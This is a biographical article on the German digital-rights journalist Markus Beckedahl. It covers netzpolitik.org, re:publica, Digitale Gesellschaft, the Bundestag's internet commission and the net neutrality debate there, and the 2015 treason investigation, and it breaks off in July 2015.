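# Markus Beckedahl: founder of netzpolitik.org, co-founder of re:publica and digital-rights campaigner

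## Founding netzpolitik.org and turning a blog into a newsroom

Markus Beckedahl is a German journalist and campaigner for digital rights, which are fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and access to information applied to digital technology. He founded the news site netzpolitik.org and left it in 2024. He also co-founded the campaigning association Digitale Gesellschaft and re:publica, a yearly Berlin conference on digital society whose programme he now heads. In 2025 he set up the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy).

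The site takes its name from the German word for internet policy, which covers how states and companies regulate, watch and use the net. Around 2001 this was a niche subject. Beckedahl later recalled that in the early days he and his colleagues celebrated if the Bundestag, the German parliament, debated such a topic once a month. The questions were scattered among programmers, lawyers and civil-liberties groups. They included whether companies should be able to patent software, whether public offices should depend on Microsoft, whether record labels could go after people who swapped music files, and whether phone companies should have to store everyone's connection data for possible police use, a duty known as data retention. *Netzpolitik* put all of these under one heading, on the view that rules about technology were becoming rules about what people could read, copy and say unobserved.

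### From the Green youth board to a blog

Around 2001, Beckedahl sat on the federal board of the Greens' youth organisation. After the attacks of 11 September, the federal government, in which the Greens were the junior partner, passed two packages of security laws. Critics nicknamed them the "Otto catalogues" after the interior minister, Otto Schily. The Humanistische Union, Germany's oldest civil-liberties organisation, coordinated an alliance against the laws, and Beckedahl, then in his mid-twenties, turned up at its office. He recalled this in *Dankesrede zur Verleihung des Fritz-Bauer-Preises der Humanistischen Union* (2021), his speech accepting the organisation's Fritz Bauer Prize. He said the resistance was small and had to contend with the spirit of the "war on terror", but the experience made him want to keep fighting surveillance and, not much later, to start netzpolitik.org.

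Global Voices' *Skypecast* (2005) introduced Beckedahl as chairman and co-founder of Netzwerk Neue Medien, a small digital-rights group, and as the man behind newthinking communications, an internet agency with political ambitions. He explained there that he blogged because the mainstream media paid too little attention to human rights and free speech online. Hooffacker (2010), in *Laudatio auf Markus Beckedahl, netzpolitik.org, Preisträger in der Sparte Internet*, still named newthinking as the site's operator. So netzpolitik.org was a sideline to Beckedahl's agency work for most of its first decade.

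Accounts differ on when netzpolitik.org began. Beckedahl has usually given 2002, as do most profiles, including the Goethe-Institut's *German Media Bloggers*, an interview collection from about 2017. But in his 2021 speech at the Fritz Bauer Prize ceremony he spoke of an eighteen-year history, which points to 2003. The former federal justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger gave the prize address there, *Laudatio zur Fritz-Bauer-Preis Verleihung*, and described a simple news blog of 2002 that grew into a platform in 2004. The editors celebrated the site's twentieth birthday in 2024, with a conference in Berlin that September, as heise online reported in *Build networks! Netzpolitik.org celebrates 20 years with a conference*.

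Evidence from the time supports the later year. The current run of posts starts in August 2004 with a press release about software patents, and Beckedahl marked the blog's first birthday in August 2005. A different blog, on different software, had already stood at the same address in 2003. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, where the earliest copy dates from December 2004. Most likely, the project began informally in 2002, as its founder remembers, and the site people now read dates from August 2004.

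The blog quickly gained recognition. In June 2005 it won a free-expression award from Reporters Without Borders, which had shortlisted about 60 blogs and let internet users vote, according to EDRi (2005), the European association of digital-rights groups that included Netzwerk Neue Medien. Hooffacker noted that by 2010 it was the most-linked German-language blog, ahead of the well-known press watchdog Bildblog.

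### Reporting a law before it is a law

Beckedahl started the site because he wanted a place that collected information on internet policy and hadn't found one. He told Goethe-Institut that it began as a "link sling", with brief posts that pointed to things elsewhere. The December 2004 front page that Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger found, for example, had items on the service-sector union ver.di backing free software, an alliance for education and science submitting an expert report on copyright, and an event on biometrics.

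Netzpolitik.org's more distinctive method was to report on laws while they were still being drafted. A German government bill begins as a *Referentenentwurf*, a draft that civil servants write and circulate before the cabinet adopts it and long before parliament votes. Most newsrooms take notice when there is a vote or a controversy. Netzpolitik.org tried to obtain the draft and publish it in full. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who knew the process from the ministry's side, credited the practice with starting some public debates that would not otherwise have happened. She also said it let outside groups that depend on public information contribute their expertise while there was still time.

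The editors did the same with other papers, which they obtained from contacts or through freedom-of-information requests. Their motto was roughly that they don't just have documents, they publish them. In the 2021 speech to the Humanistische Union, Beckedahl said that publishing documents increases trust, because readers can check the reporting against the source, and lets others build on the material. He added that the site did not always do it, since there are sometimes good reasons not to.

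In 2009 Beckedahl published an internal memo by Berlin's data protection commissioner about the railway company Deutsche Bahn, which had been screening its employees' data. The company sent him his first formal warning letter, alleging that he had disclosed business secrets and infringed copyright. He refused to sign the undertaking it demanded.

Official material can be wrong, even when it is published accurately. The Federal Office of Justice's statistics for 2019 greatly overstated the number of cases in which police had used a "state trojan", spyware that investigators place on a suspect's device. Netzpolitik.org ran the incorrect headline that police were using it daily. The real number was very small, and somebody compiling the figures had apparently confused two legal bases. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger fairly counts the story among the site's successes, because the attention forced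 a correction.

Few German journalists were watching Brussels either, though much of the law that governs the internet in Germany starts as EU law. In *Die Netzweltverbesserer* (Peteranderl, 2018), a profile for a magazine for journalists, Beckedahl complained that German media covered this law only after the decisions had been made, then ran about like cackling hens asking where it had come from. He thought most outlets could not afford to cover it earlier, since EU procedure bores readers. Netzpolitik.org could, because its readers paid for it directly. In 2018 the site sent one of its editors, Alexander Fanta, to Brussels as a correspondent, at first for a three-month trial. In Berlin, Andre Meister had already spent years on work that advertisers would probably not have funded, writing down what witnesses said in the public sessions of the parliamentary inquiry into the intelligence services,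 which ended in 2017.

### The web-blocking law of 2009

The campaign against "Zensursula" best shows how the site combined reporting and protest. The nickname joins *Zensur*, censorship, to the first name of Ursula von der Leyen, then the federal family minister. She wanted internet providers to block websites with images of child abuse, using a list kept by the federal criminal police, and to show a stop sign to anyone who tried to open them.

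Beckedahl shared the protest's position, expressed in its slogan *Löschen statt Sperren* ("delete, don't block"). He argued that if the authorities know where the material is, they should have it taken off the server, because a block only hides it. When the provider 1&1 floated a milder scheme that users would control themselves, without interfering with the network, he still thought deletion was more logical.

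His second argument was that once providers had the machinery for blocking, other interests would want to use it. On the day of the vote, he warned in an interview with the public broadcaster's news site that parliament was opening Pandora's box. *The dawning of Internet censorship in Germany*, his English account for EDRi, described a music industry already cheered by the thought of getting the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay banned. Unlike many slippery-slope arguments, his was supported by named examples. Netzpolitik.org also reported that a coalition with links to the video industry was pressing for a tougher version of the law.

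The protest's main instrument was a petition to the Bundestag, which Franziska Heine, not Beckedahl, had submitted. It drew 50,000 signatures in four days and had 128,200 with 22 hours left, more than any earlier petition on parliament's online system. Newspapers and evening-news broadcasters now picked up the criticism, which had until then stayed mostly online. Goetzke (2009), in an English report on the protest, described some of the work that went into collecting signatures, such as a website that guided people with no technical background through the complicated signing procedure.

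Beckedahl's posts from those weeks, collected in *Alle Artikel von Markus Beckedahl*, read like campaign bulletins. He criticised the public radio station Deutschlandfunk for leaving the record-breaking petition out of a news item on petitions. When the family ministry tried to get the big German social networks to sign a declaration supporting the plan, the site first reported that they were agreeing, and a few days later Beckedahl reported the opposite. On the eve of the vote, he and others were painting banners for a vigil in Berlin.

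The charity Deutsche Kinderhilfe set out to beat the petition by collecting 100,000 signatures in support of the government's plans, and sent collectors to football stadiums and public squares, as Focus reported in *Internetzensur* (2009).

The Bundestag passed the law on 18 June 2009 anyway. It came into force in February 2010, but by then a new coalition of Christian Democrats and liberals was in office and told the police not to use the blocking powers. Parliament repealed the law in December 2011, before any provider had to put up a stop sign under it.

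The petition failed in its immediate aim, and it took a change of government to end the law. But the liberals who entered that government had been on the protesters' side. The Humanistische Union's announcement, *Demonstration "Löschen statt Sperren"* (2009), lists Jimmy Schulz of the liberal FDP as a speaker at a Munich demonstration two days after the vote, alongside a Green and a member of the Pirate Party. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger became justice minister in the new cabinet. The protest probably made it easier for the liberals to insist on dropping the blocks. Netzpolitik.org was an early and loud voice in that protest, but the record doesn't show how much it contributed to the outcome.

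### Staff and money

Beckedahl was the site's only staff member for its first years, and he used to publish posts before fixing the spelling. Meister, who had blogged there before, joined as an employee in 2012, and the newsroom grew to three.

In May 2016, when Beckedahl gave an interview to the Luxembourg magazine forum, six people worked at netzpolitik.org, alongside volunteers who wrote when something in their field came up. Four fifths of its income came from donations and the rest from advertising and job notices. He would not accept state money, and would take money from large corporations or IT lobby groups only after a serious argument. He admitted that the companies he would have turned away had never approached him. Around a year later, he put the site's readership at about 60,000 users a day.

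By October 2018 netzpolitik.org employed 16 people, including three student assistants, who shared ten full-time posts. Peteranderl describes the site as wholly funded by donations. It received about 30,000 euros a month, much of it from 2,500 standing orders, and the editors published the accounts monthly. Some readers gave one euro a month, others gave about 100, and one made an unexpected donation of 12,000. The 2015 treason investigation had brought a surge in donations that paid for some of the hiring, but Meister said that within a month the money was again coming from people who actually read the site.

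Thirty thousand euros across ten full-time posts is only 3,000 euros per post, before paying for rent, servers and the employer's social contributions. All editors earned the same. They had no fixed hours or article quotas, and since most people overlapped only around lunchtime, nobody covered the morning's news. The team had still adopted some ordinary newsroom routines: a weekly editorial meeting, rough responsibilities by subject, and a rule that a second person read every piece before publication.

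### Journalists or activists

As netzpolitik.org grew, people argued more about what it was. Some critics called it a "green submarine", meaning that it served the Green party while presenting itself as neutral. Beckedahl told forum that this was absurd. He had sat on the youth board about 15 years earlier, before he founded the site, and two or three of his editors were inactive members of various parties. He said it was hardly his fault that almost no conservatives had progressive views about the internet.

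That answer omits a few things. In June 2009 he had welcomed a Swedish Pirate Party politician's decision to join the Green group in the European Parliament, because he thought the Greens had the most progressive internet policy there. In 2010 the Greens nominated him as an expert to a parliamentary commission on the internet. But the laws that first drove him to protest came from a government that included the Greens, and the politician who praised him most warmly in 2021 was a liberal. The charge of party control therefore looks weak, though the site did lean one way. He conceded this in the same interview, saying that the site ranged from the left to the centre and that a conservative internet policy would be the opposite of what its editors wanted.

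Another complaint was that its campaigns worked by frightening people. Beckedahl conceded more on this point. He said that he and his colleagues kept asking themselves the same question, but that 15 years had taught him, to his frustration, that nobody takes an interest in good news. When people are asked to support something positive, he said, they assume someone else will do it. So when an important decision was near, an appeal had to convey urgency without overdoing it, because people who hear daily that the West is collapsing and wake up to find everything unchanged stop listening. He was candid about how to mobilise people but said little about accuracy. A reader of the Pandora's box interview might reasonably want to know how likely the writer thought the worst case was, as well as how bad it would be.

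Until 2014, netzpolitik.org's editors got into most events without press cards. That year they applied for accreditation at the Bundestag and at the Bundespressekonferenz, the correspondents' association that hosts the government's regular press conferences. It was unclear at first whether they counted as journalists or bloggers, or whether there should be a difference, and they had to fight for accreditation before they got it. Beckedahl said that from then on, officials knew what rights the site had and handed over information when they were obliged to.

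Beckedahl did not try to compromise with his critics on objectivity. He told forum that German journalists recite it like a mantra and that he considered it an illusion. His staff followed the German press code but reported openly from the standpoint of digital civil rights. They felt no duty to include every side in every article, and they deliberately did not separate opinion from news. He thought this was more transparent than newsrooms whose members also have backgrounds and networks but don't mention them. Two years later, in Peteranderl, he settled on the phrase "journalists with a stance" for people from an activist background who had partly taught themselves journalism and kept to its standards. He also noticed traditional journalists moving toward his view. Chris Köver, who had just joined from the technology magazine Wired, agreed with him that neutral journalists are a myth.

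Hearing the other side can be useful even when a publication declares its standpoint. Readers can tell from the standpoint which way an article will lean, but not which facts the writer left out, and a newsroom that lives on donations from sympathisers has little financial reason to look for those facts. In the 2018 reader survey, which drew more than 3,000 replies, readers wanted more investigations and more leaks. The editor Constanze Kurz said the audience had an activist bent.

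The site's best defence on this point is that it publishes documents. Someone who distrusts netzpolitik.org's account of a surveillance bill can read the bill itself, an option that many newspapers with a stricter idea of objectivity didn't offer at the time.

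## A conference, an association and a parliamentary commission

### re:publica

The bloggers at netzpolitik.org announced the first re:publica casually. They thought Germany needed a conference about digital life, and after discussing ideas with Spreeblick, another Berlin blog, they had decided to hold one. It ran from 11 to 13 April 2007 at the Kalkscheune, a venue in central Berlin, under the motto "Leben im Netz" ("Life on the net"). According to re:publica's history, the founders hoped for 300 guests and 700 came.

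That history names four founders: Beckedahl, Andreas Gebhard of the agency newthinking communications, and Tanja and Johnny Haeusler of Spreeblick. Chaos Communication Camp's *Markus Beckedahl* (2007), a speaker's profile from the same summer, says Beckedahl initiated and organised the event and mentions no one else. Speakers' profiles rarely credit other people, so the version with four founders is more plausible.

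For the 2013 conference, the founders invited half the speakers and filled the other half through an open call for proposals. Data protection was a main theme in 2008 and copyright in 2009, both regular subjects on Beckedahl's blog. In 2012 Neelie Kroes, the EU commissioner for digital policy, told the audience to stop worrying about ACTA, an international agreement on enforcing copyright that digital-rights groups were fighting. Some people called the event a class reunion. The blogger Anke Gröner agreed in 2010 but said that anyone who saw nothing more in it had no idea.

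By 2012 the conference had moved to the 16,000-square-metre STATION Berlin, where more than 300 speakers appeared on eight stages before 4,500 visitors. Two years later, more than 6,000 people came. The latest figure in re:publica's *About us* is more than 29,000 visits over three days in May 2026. If everyone came on all three days and was counted each time, fewer than 10,000 people attended, which would still be about fourteen times the attendance at the first conference. The team has also held events abroad, in Dublin, Thessaloniki and Accra among other places, and moved the conference online during the pandemic.

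The conference has received public money from Medienboard Berlin-Brandenburg, which funds film and media in the region, and from the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, the federal agency for civic education. Beckedahl would not take state money for netzpolitik.org, so he evidently accepted a looser rule for the conference. The difference is defensible, since a newsroom that reports on ministries has more to lose from public funding than a conference does. Still, the organisers choose the speakers that a large part of the field hears, and funders may have views on those choices.

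### Digitale Gesellschaft

Beckedahl presented the association Digitale Gesellschaft ("Digital Society") at the fifth re:publica in April 2011. He had founded it in 2010 with Andreas Gebhard, Andre Meister, Markus Reuter, Matthias Mehldau, Falk Steiner, Benjamin von der Ahe, Rüdiger Weis and John Weitzmann. The trade magazine W&V reported in *Re Publica: Beckedahl will "Digitale Gesellschaft" gründen* that the initiative came from the circle around his blog. He told the news agency dpa that he wanted to give users a voice and build an organisation focused on campaigns.

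Volunteers had improvised most of the 2009 campaign against web blocking, which mainly reached people who were already online. Digitale Gesellschaft was meant to keep a campaign infrastructure ready for the next dispute and to reach people who were not comfortable online.

Beckedahl modelled Digitale Gesellschaft on Greenpeace and did not want an internet version of the ADAC, Germany's mass-membership motoring club. Greenpeace in Germany has few voting members and many paying supporters. Digitale Gesellschaft began in a similar way and had only about thirty members in May 2012. Its statutes, the *Satzung* (2016), still distinguish ordinary members from supporting members.

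People had apparently expected a more open association. Its representatives replied that "obviously we have not made sufficiently clear" what it was for, according to a rough English version posted to an online directory (justingriffis, 2011, *Digitale Gesellschaft*). They said its purpose was to create capacity for campaigns. They would have preferred a foundation but lacked the money, and they also considered a foundation less transparent. Beckedahl answered that a small group had to build the structure before it could let more people in.

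Limiting votes to a small group is a sensible way to run campaigns, because thirty people can agree on a poster faster than three thousand. It fits less well with the promise to give users a voice, since most users could donate or join in but had no vote on what the association said in their name.

Its campaigns were mostly defensive. According to EDRi's *Digitale Gesellschaft*, the association launched halbesnetz.de ("half the net") in 2012, an online campaign against the phone company Vodafone. It accused Vodafone of violating net neutrality, the rule that network operators treat all internet traffic alike. At re:publica the same year, Beckedahl presented a scheme in which internet users would become "virtual godparents" to members of parliament and report publicly on their exchanges with them. He said many initiatives simply had to be stopped, and named data retention and ACTA. stol.it's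 *Republica: neue Modelle für Internet, Gesellschaft, Politik gesucht* quotes him as regretting that the whole debate on internet policy was still a defensive battle.

In 2013 the association's campaign right2remix.org called for a right in European copyright law to rework existing songs, films and pictures, and invited people to send in links to their favourite remixes. That June, while Barack Obama was visiting Berlin, the association led a demonstration at Checkpoint Charlie against PRISM, the American intelligence agency NSA's surveillance programme.

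Beckedahl chaired the association in its first years. His late-2011 speaker profile for the Chaos Communication Congress also lists a seat on the media council of the broadcasting regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg, and personal membership of the German UNESCO commission.

### A seat in parliament without a mandate

On 4 March 2010 the Bundestag voted unanimously to set up an Enquete commission on the internet and digital society, in which 17 members of parliament and 17 outside experts would sit and vote together and then report to parliament. The parliamentary groups chose the experts, and the Greens chose Beckedahl. According to the Bundestag's final report, *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), the 34 members came from 29 professions, from programmers and engineers to artists and trade unionists. Eleven of the 17 politicians were in their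 first term.

The experts were formally independent, but several found they had less freedom than they had hoped. The artist and campaigner padeluun complained in the final report that experts could not print a document in the Bundestag without going through a parliamentary group, and that they got much internal information only that way. He often had the deciding vote between the camps, and he said people tried to put him under public pressure. Alvar Freude, whom the Social Democrats (SPD) had nominated, said the governing coalition controlled its experts' votes surprisingly well, and that even factual errors sometimes stayed in a text because the wrong people had asked for the correction. He was happier with the SPD, which let him speak in its meetings and vote as he liked.

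The members had planned four working groups but formed twelve project groups, which met 179 times. Each group described its subject and made recommendations to parliament in a report of 70 to 150 pages. Members who lost a vote could have their own text printed as a *Sondervotum*, a minority opinion.

Unlike earlier commissions, this one met in public from the start and put all 20 of its plenary sittings online. The project groups did most of the real work, and members disagreed about how open they should be. Deutscher Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll 12. Sitzung* (2011) records that the Left party moved in July 2011 to make the groups' meetings public in principle, and that the majority rejected the motion. Opponents wanted people to be able to change their minds in private, without having to explain themselves. Each group eventually decided for itself, and most chose to meet in public.

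The commission also invited the public to help as its informal "18th expert". From February 2011 people could comment on working papers, propose changes and rate one another's ideas on a website running the software Adhocracy. The Bundestag's presiding officers had resisted the plan, so a non-profit association, Liquid Democracy, hosted the site on its own servers. About 3,250 people registered, fewer than the commission had expected, and votes often drew only a handful or a few dozen participants.

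Annette Mühlberg, another of the experts, blamed the procedure. The project groups published only texts they had already agreed on, so the public became involved after most of the thinking was done. Even so, the media literacy group took two of its twelve recommendations word for word from the website. The net neutrality group had started before the site existed, so it at first relied on a forum and on questions the public could submit for a hearing in October 2010, according to Deutscher Bundestag (2011).

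### The dispute over net neutrality

The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Netzneutralität* lists Beckedahl as one of nine voting members of that group. The Christian Democrat Peter Tauber chaired it, and Constanze Kurz, who is also an editor at netzpolitik.org, was his deputy.

Despite its public quarrels, the group agreed that operators should not control content or block websites. Its members also all wanted to preserve the "best effort" internet, in which the network forwards every packet as well as it can, regardless of content. They disagreed about whether this needed a law, and whether operators should be free to sell faster service classes alongside the ordinary internet.

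The coalition of Christian Democrats and liberals thought existing rules were enough. Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschussdrucksache 17(24)41* (2011), the draft report, stated that a majority saw no acute threat to net neutrality in Germany, mainly because of competition. Beckedahl, Freude and colleagues (2011), in *Sondervotum der Fraktionen der SPD, DIE LINKE und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN*, set out the alternative. Eight experts signed it together with the three opposition groups. Their main demands were these:

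- The telecommunications act should name net neutrality as a goal of regulation and define it as the equal transmission of data regardless of origin, destination, content, application, protocol or device.
- The law should expressly forbid discrimination in carrying data, and treat mobile and fixed networks alike unless there were compelling reasons not to.
- The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, should get powers to measure, inspect and punish, and should report to parliament every year.
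- Only neutral products should carry the label "internet access". A restricted mobile tariff could at most call itself "online access".
- The law should ban deep packet inspection, a technique by which operators look inside data packets.

The proposal still allowed operators to fend off attacks, follow a customer's own choices and keep traffic moving during congestion. They could also give priority to time-critical services, provided that this did not make anything else run worse.

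The commission debated both texts on 17 October 2011. The minutes, Deutscher Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 13. Sitzung* (2011), record an ill-tempered afternoon that began with a fight over two outside studies, one on how authors earn money and the other on how net neutrality affects employment. The commission had agreed in principle in July to order the studies, but the coalition now wanted to drop both, and it won. Beckedahl said he was irritated that members were reopening a unanimous decision. The Christian Democrat Jens Koeppen denied that it had been unanimous, and Tauber pointed out that only two of the eight researchers approached were willing to do the work.

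When the debate turned to net neutrality, Beckedahl made two main arguments. First, operators justified service classes by citing network bottlenecks, but the large providers had confirmed none when the group asked them. Second, if operators could charge extra for priority, the infrastructure industry would decide which content reached users and on what terms. He said parliament had to act early because such a development would be hard or impossible to reverse.

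Jimmy Schulz of the liberal FDP disagreed. He said every participant in the group's hearing had testified that there was no lasting violation of net neutrality, and he saw no sense in passing laws in advance for a problem that did not exist. He added that anyone with internet telephony at home already gave phone calls priority over other data and was glad of it. The law professor Hubertus Gersdorf thought a two-class net acceptable if there was an objective reason for the classes. He also saw a social benefit, since people who did not want a costly service would not have to pay for it.

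Tauber noticed that the camps had swapped roles. The opposition usually told the state to keep out of the internet, but this time it wanted more state involvement. The web-blocking protest had united liberals and digital-rights activists against government interference, but they had never had to agree on what to do about interference by companies.

The coalition found no proven harm and concluded that no law was necessary. Beckedahl reasoned in the same way that service classes were unnecessary because there was no proven congestion. His inference was weaker than it sounded, because the providers had supplied no substantial figures, as Kurz told the commission, and missing figures don't show that a network has spare capacity. But Kurz also had the best evidence against the coalition: three of the four big mobile operators were actively disrupting internet telephony, which competed with their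 own phone calls. Schulz conceded that mobile companies kept trying things but trusted the market to correct them, which was optimistic when most of the big operators were disrupting a rival service.

Beckedahl misunderstood the regulator's president as saying that the agency was not responsible for violations on mobile networks. Wolfgang Schulz, an expert who had signed the same proposal, corrected him. The president had said that the legal basis was insufficient if parliament wanted him to intervene. That statement was more useful to someone asking for a new law.

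He also moved to strike a sentence saying that bottlenecks could occur in the backbone, the trunk lines of the internet. Bernhard Rohleder, another expert, defended it by citing the temporary collapse that followed the publication of the Starr report on Bill Clinton in 1998. Beckedahl replied that an example from the last millennium wasn't a strong argument. But Martin Dörmann of the SPD, his ally on the main question, thought that one could not rule out bottlenecks in theory, and noted that the agreed text already said that no fundamental capacity problem was expected. The commission rejected the motion. Soon afterwards Beckedahl proposed that the Greens' remaining objections go into the report as minority opinions, without a separate vote on each.

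The coalition's recommendations then failed to win a majority, and so did the opposition's. The vote was 17 to 17, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Internet-Enquete* (2011). Since the coalition nominally had more seats, at least one of its experts must have voted with the other side. Both sets went into the report as minority opinions, and the commission as a whole made no recommendation on the question that had divided it most.

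The SPD presented this as a defeat for the government, which was fair, because the coalition had failed to get an expert body to endorse doing without a law. But the vote came only three days before the Bundestag was due to hold its final debate on the new telecommunications act. The commission had meant to finish the chapter in July. According to the SPD parliamentary group's partisan but specific account of the July meeting, the coalition lost several votes on copyright when some of its own experts sided with the opposition, and then used procedure to postpone the rest.

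Beckedahl had given his view of the commission on his own site after the July meeting, linking to an interview with the newspaper taz under the headline *Lobbyverbände finden mehr Gehör* ("Lobby groups get more of a hearing") (Beckedahl, 2011). To politicians who said there was already a watchdog, he replied that the regulator lacked the resources to monitor the telecoms companies adequately. He had a vote on the commission and made no secret of his seat, but his readers were getting their account of the dispute from one of the parties to it.

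On 17 October the commission adopted a motion from Beckedahl, the Greens and the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann to have its interim reports translated into English and French.

The commission finished in 2013. *Deutsche Netzpolitik*, an assessment by FIfF, an association of socially minded computer scientists, put the commission's output at 2,000 pages and about 400 recommendations. Its headline played on the German saying about leaping like a tiger and landing as a bedside rug, which describes an ambitious start that comes to little. But all 34 members agreed that the Bundestag should have a permanent committee for the internet and digital society. Beckedahl titled his closing contribution to the final report "Mehr Experimente wagen" ("Dare more experiments").

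## The 2015 treason investigation

In 2015, two years after his parliamentary commission finished, Beckedahl was a suspect in a treason investigation over two netzpolitik.org articles that he had not written.

### Two articles by Andre Meister

Andre Meister wrote both articles. On 25 February 2015 he published an extract from the 2013 budget plan of the Verfassungsschutz, Germany's domestic intelligence service. The service wanted to spend 2.75 million euros on what it called the mass analysis of internet content. EDRi's *Haushaltsplan technische Unterstuetzung* (2015) reproduces the passage. The service planned to work with outside research partners to build a system that would gather and evaluate large amounts of internet data. It hoped to find hidden connections between people and groups it was watching, and to notice sooner when lone attackers were becoming radicalised.

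On 15 April Meister followed up by publishing in full the confidential plan for a new unit called "Extended Specialist Support Internet", with its staffing plan. *Classified Department*, the English version of his article, went online the same evening and described 75 full-time posts in six sections. Staff in Cologne and Berlin would decode intercepted chats and emails, work out where people under surveillance had been and whom they talked to, and develop ways of tapping servers and online forums. Meister twice sent the service questions before publishing and got no answer.

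He presented the new unit as the one that would do the mass analysis, which fits the budget extract well. But the passages he quoted from the second paper are mostly about people whose communications the service was already intercepting individually, although the unit was also supposed to analyse "all kinds of data" from other sources.

Several German media outlets had already reported on the unit in June 2014, and the service itself had confirmed its existence then. According to the English-language news site The Local, the service said it would only target terrorists and extremists and would not collect data en masse. On 4 March 2015, between Meister's two articles, a junior interior minister answered questions about the project in the Bundestag. Meister added the original text, with its staff numbers and methods.

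### From a complaint to a letter

The president of the Verfassungsschutz, Hans-Georg Maaßen, told the interior ministry about the first article the day after it appeared. His service filed a criminal complaint with the Berlin police on 25 March and another on 16 April. The police passed both to Harald Range, the Federal Prosecutor General, whose office handles crimes against the state. The federal government gave these dates in its answer to questions from the Greens (Deutscher Bundestag, *Strafrecht und Pressefreiheit*, 2015).

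The complaints were formally against persons unknown, meaning whoever had leaked the papers. They mentioned Beckedahl and Meister in describing events, but did not accuse them of anything or use the word treason. The Berlin police then asked the service whether the papers might be state secrets, and it replied on 30 April with a legal opinion that they were. Range's office took that opinion into account and on 13 May opened an investigation for treason against the two journalists and their unknown source.

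Beckedahl has always regarded Maaßen as the man behind the case. The government's answer largely supports him, since there would probably have been no case without the complaints and the opinion. But the prosecutors chose the offence and the suspects, and they could have judged the opinion differently.

Range was more cautious than his later reputation suggests. On 19 May he prohibited searches and arrests and ordered that an independent expert assess whether the papers were state secrets. Several people he approached declined, and in June he engaged Jan-Hendrik Dietrich, a law professor at the federal government's college for civil servants.

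The radio station Deutschlandfunk made the complaints public in early July. Headlines collected in *Schlagwort*, netzpolitik.org's archive page on the prosecutor's office, show that the editors at first thought only their sources were in danger. On 30 July they received a letter, dated 24 July, that listed Meister, Beckedahl and "Unknown" as suspects and gave the titles of the two articles and the minute each was published. Biselli published the text of the letter the same day in *Suspicion of Treason*.

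The prosecutors included Beckedahl because he was legally responsible for the blog. They treated him, Meister and the source as joint perpetrators of the suspected offence. They also had a practical reason to send the letter when they did, because notifying a suspect interrupts the limitation period under German law, and Berlin's press law keeps that period short for publications. The letter cited both provisions.

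In his 2021 speech to the Humanistische Union, Beckedahl said it was chance and luck that they heard of the case before their homes and office could be searched. According to the government, nobody in Range's office had proposed a search. The office might have proposed one if an expert had found against the journalists, but Beckedahl was probably in less danger of a raid than he thought.

### What counts as a state secret

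Section 94 of the criminal code, which defines treason, applies to anyone who publishes a state secret, or passes it to an unauthorised person, in order to harm Germany or help a foreign power. The disclosure must also create a danger of serious harm to the country's external security. The minimum sentence is one year in prison. The prosecutors' fallback was section 95, a lesser offence that covers disclosing state secrets and does not require intent to harm Germany.

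Hardly anyone believed that the two men wanted to harm Germany. Heiko Maas, the Social Democratic justice minister, publicly doubted it the day after the letter arrived. In The Intercept's *German Journalists Investigated for Treason after Publishing Surveillance Leaks* (2015), Meister said that "Germany won't be invaded because of our reporting". That was a good answer to a charge under section 94 but not under section 95, which can make a journalist guilty even with the best of motives. Both offences, however, require a state secret, so the case would fail if the papers were not state secrets.

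Under section 93, a state secret is information that only a limited group of people can access and that the state must keep from foreign powers to avert a danger of serious harm to its external security. Dietrich's 2016 article *Rekonstruktion eines Staatsgeheimnisses* explains that the legal test is whether the information really is secret, not how it is officially marked. The service's budget plans are usually marked "secret", and the plan for the new unit was marked "confidential", a lower level. The law also excludes facts that violate the free democratic basic order, so the state cannot use treason law to hide an attack on its own constitution.

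The Verfassungsschutz based its case on staff numbers for a specific task and details of methods. It argued that foreign intelligence services could combine these with other information to judge how likely Germany was to catch their spies, and then avoid detection. In its view, this could seriously damage Germany's ability to defend itself in a particularly important area.

Critics replied that the papers contained little that was new. The government answered that its junior minister had told parliament only what was already public, not the sensitive details, which is a fair distinction. A weaker objection rested on a report by the broadcaster NDR, cited in Index on Censorship's *Germany*, that more than a hundred of the service's employees had access to the papers. A hundred people with security clearance can still be a limited group, and Dietrich describes strict rules on who may read and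 copy such papers.

The weakest part of the service's argument was its claim that the disclosure was dangerous. Foreign spies presumably already assumed that German counter-intelligence read emails and chat messages and mapped people's contacts. Learning that 75 people would work on this would not have helped them much to evade it. The opinion is classified, though, and may have contained better reasons than the government's short summary.

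### The press-freedom case

The journalists objected to more than the legal definition. Meister told The Intercept that the investigation was a direct attack on press freedom, unlike anything Germany had seen for about 50 years, and that it intimidated both the media and potential sources. He argued that the public needs whistleblowers in order to learn what the state does in its name and with its money. This argument would hold even if the articles had inconvenienced the service.

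He compared the investigation to the Spiegel affair of 1962, when the authorities searched the offices of Der Spiegel and arrested several of its journalists after the magazine reported that the armed forces were only partly able to defend the country. *The Netzpolitik.org affair* also points out that the leaked information was not very new in either case. But in 2015 nobody went to prison and no police entered the newsroom, partly because the law and the courts had become more protective of journalists since 1962.

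One of those protections may explain why the choice of offence mattered so much. Since 2012, journalists have been exempt from prosecution for certain ways of helping an official break confidentiality, such as publishing what the official passes on, but the exemption doesn't cover treason. The political monthly Blätter suspected that Maaßen wanted to frighten journalists and find the leak whatever it took, because a treason investigation lets the authorities tap phones, bug homes and follow people for long periods. The service didn't ask for a treason case in its complaints, but its legal opinion made one possible.

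### Range, Maas and eleven days in summer

Beckedahl and Meister had put the letter online, and the story was soon leading the news. Within 48 hours, several thousand people were demonstrating in Berlin and calling for Range's resignation, according to *Missing link*, heise online's 2025 retrospective on the affair. Beckedahl put the number at 2,500. One poster read "Maaßen to Moscow, Snowden to Berlin". The German Journalists' Association called the prosecutors' action completely excessive, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe complained to the German foreign minister. The timing was awkward for the government because netzpolitik.org was due to receive an award the following week from "Germany – Land of Ideas", a joint initiative of the government and industry.

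Range announced on 31 July that he would put the investigation on hold, citing the value of press freedom. The same day he spoke by phone with the state secretary at the justice ministry. By the ministry's account, they agreed that the ministry would write its own assessment by 6 August and that Range would withdraw Dietrich's commission at once.

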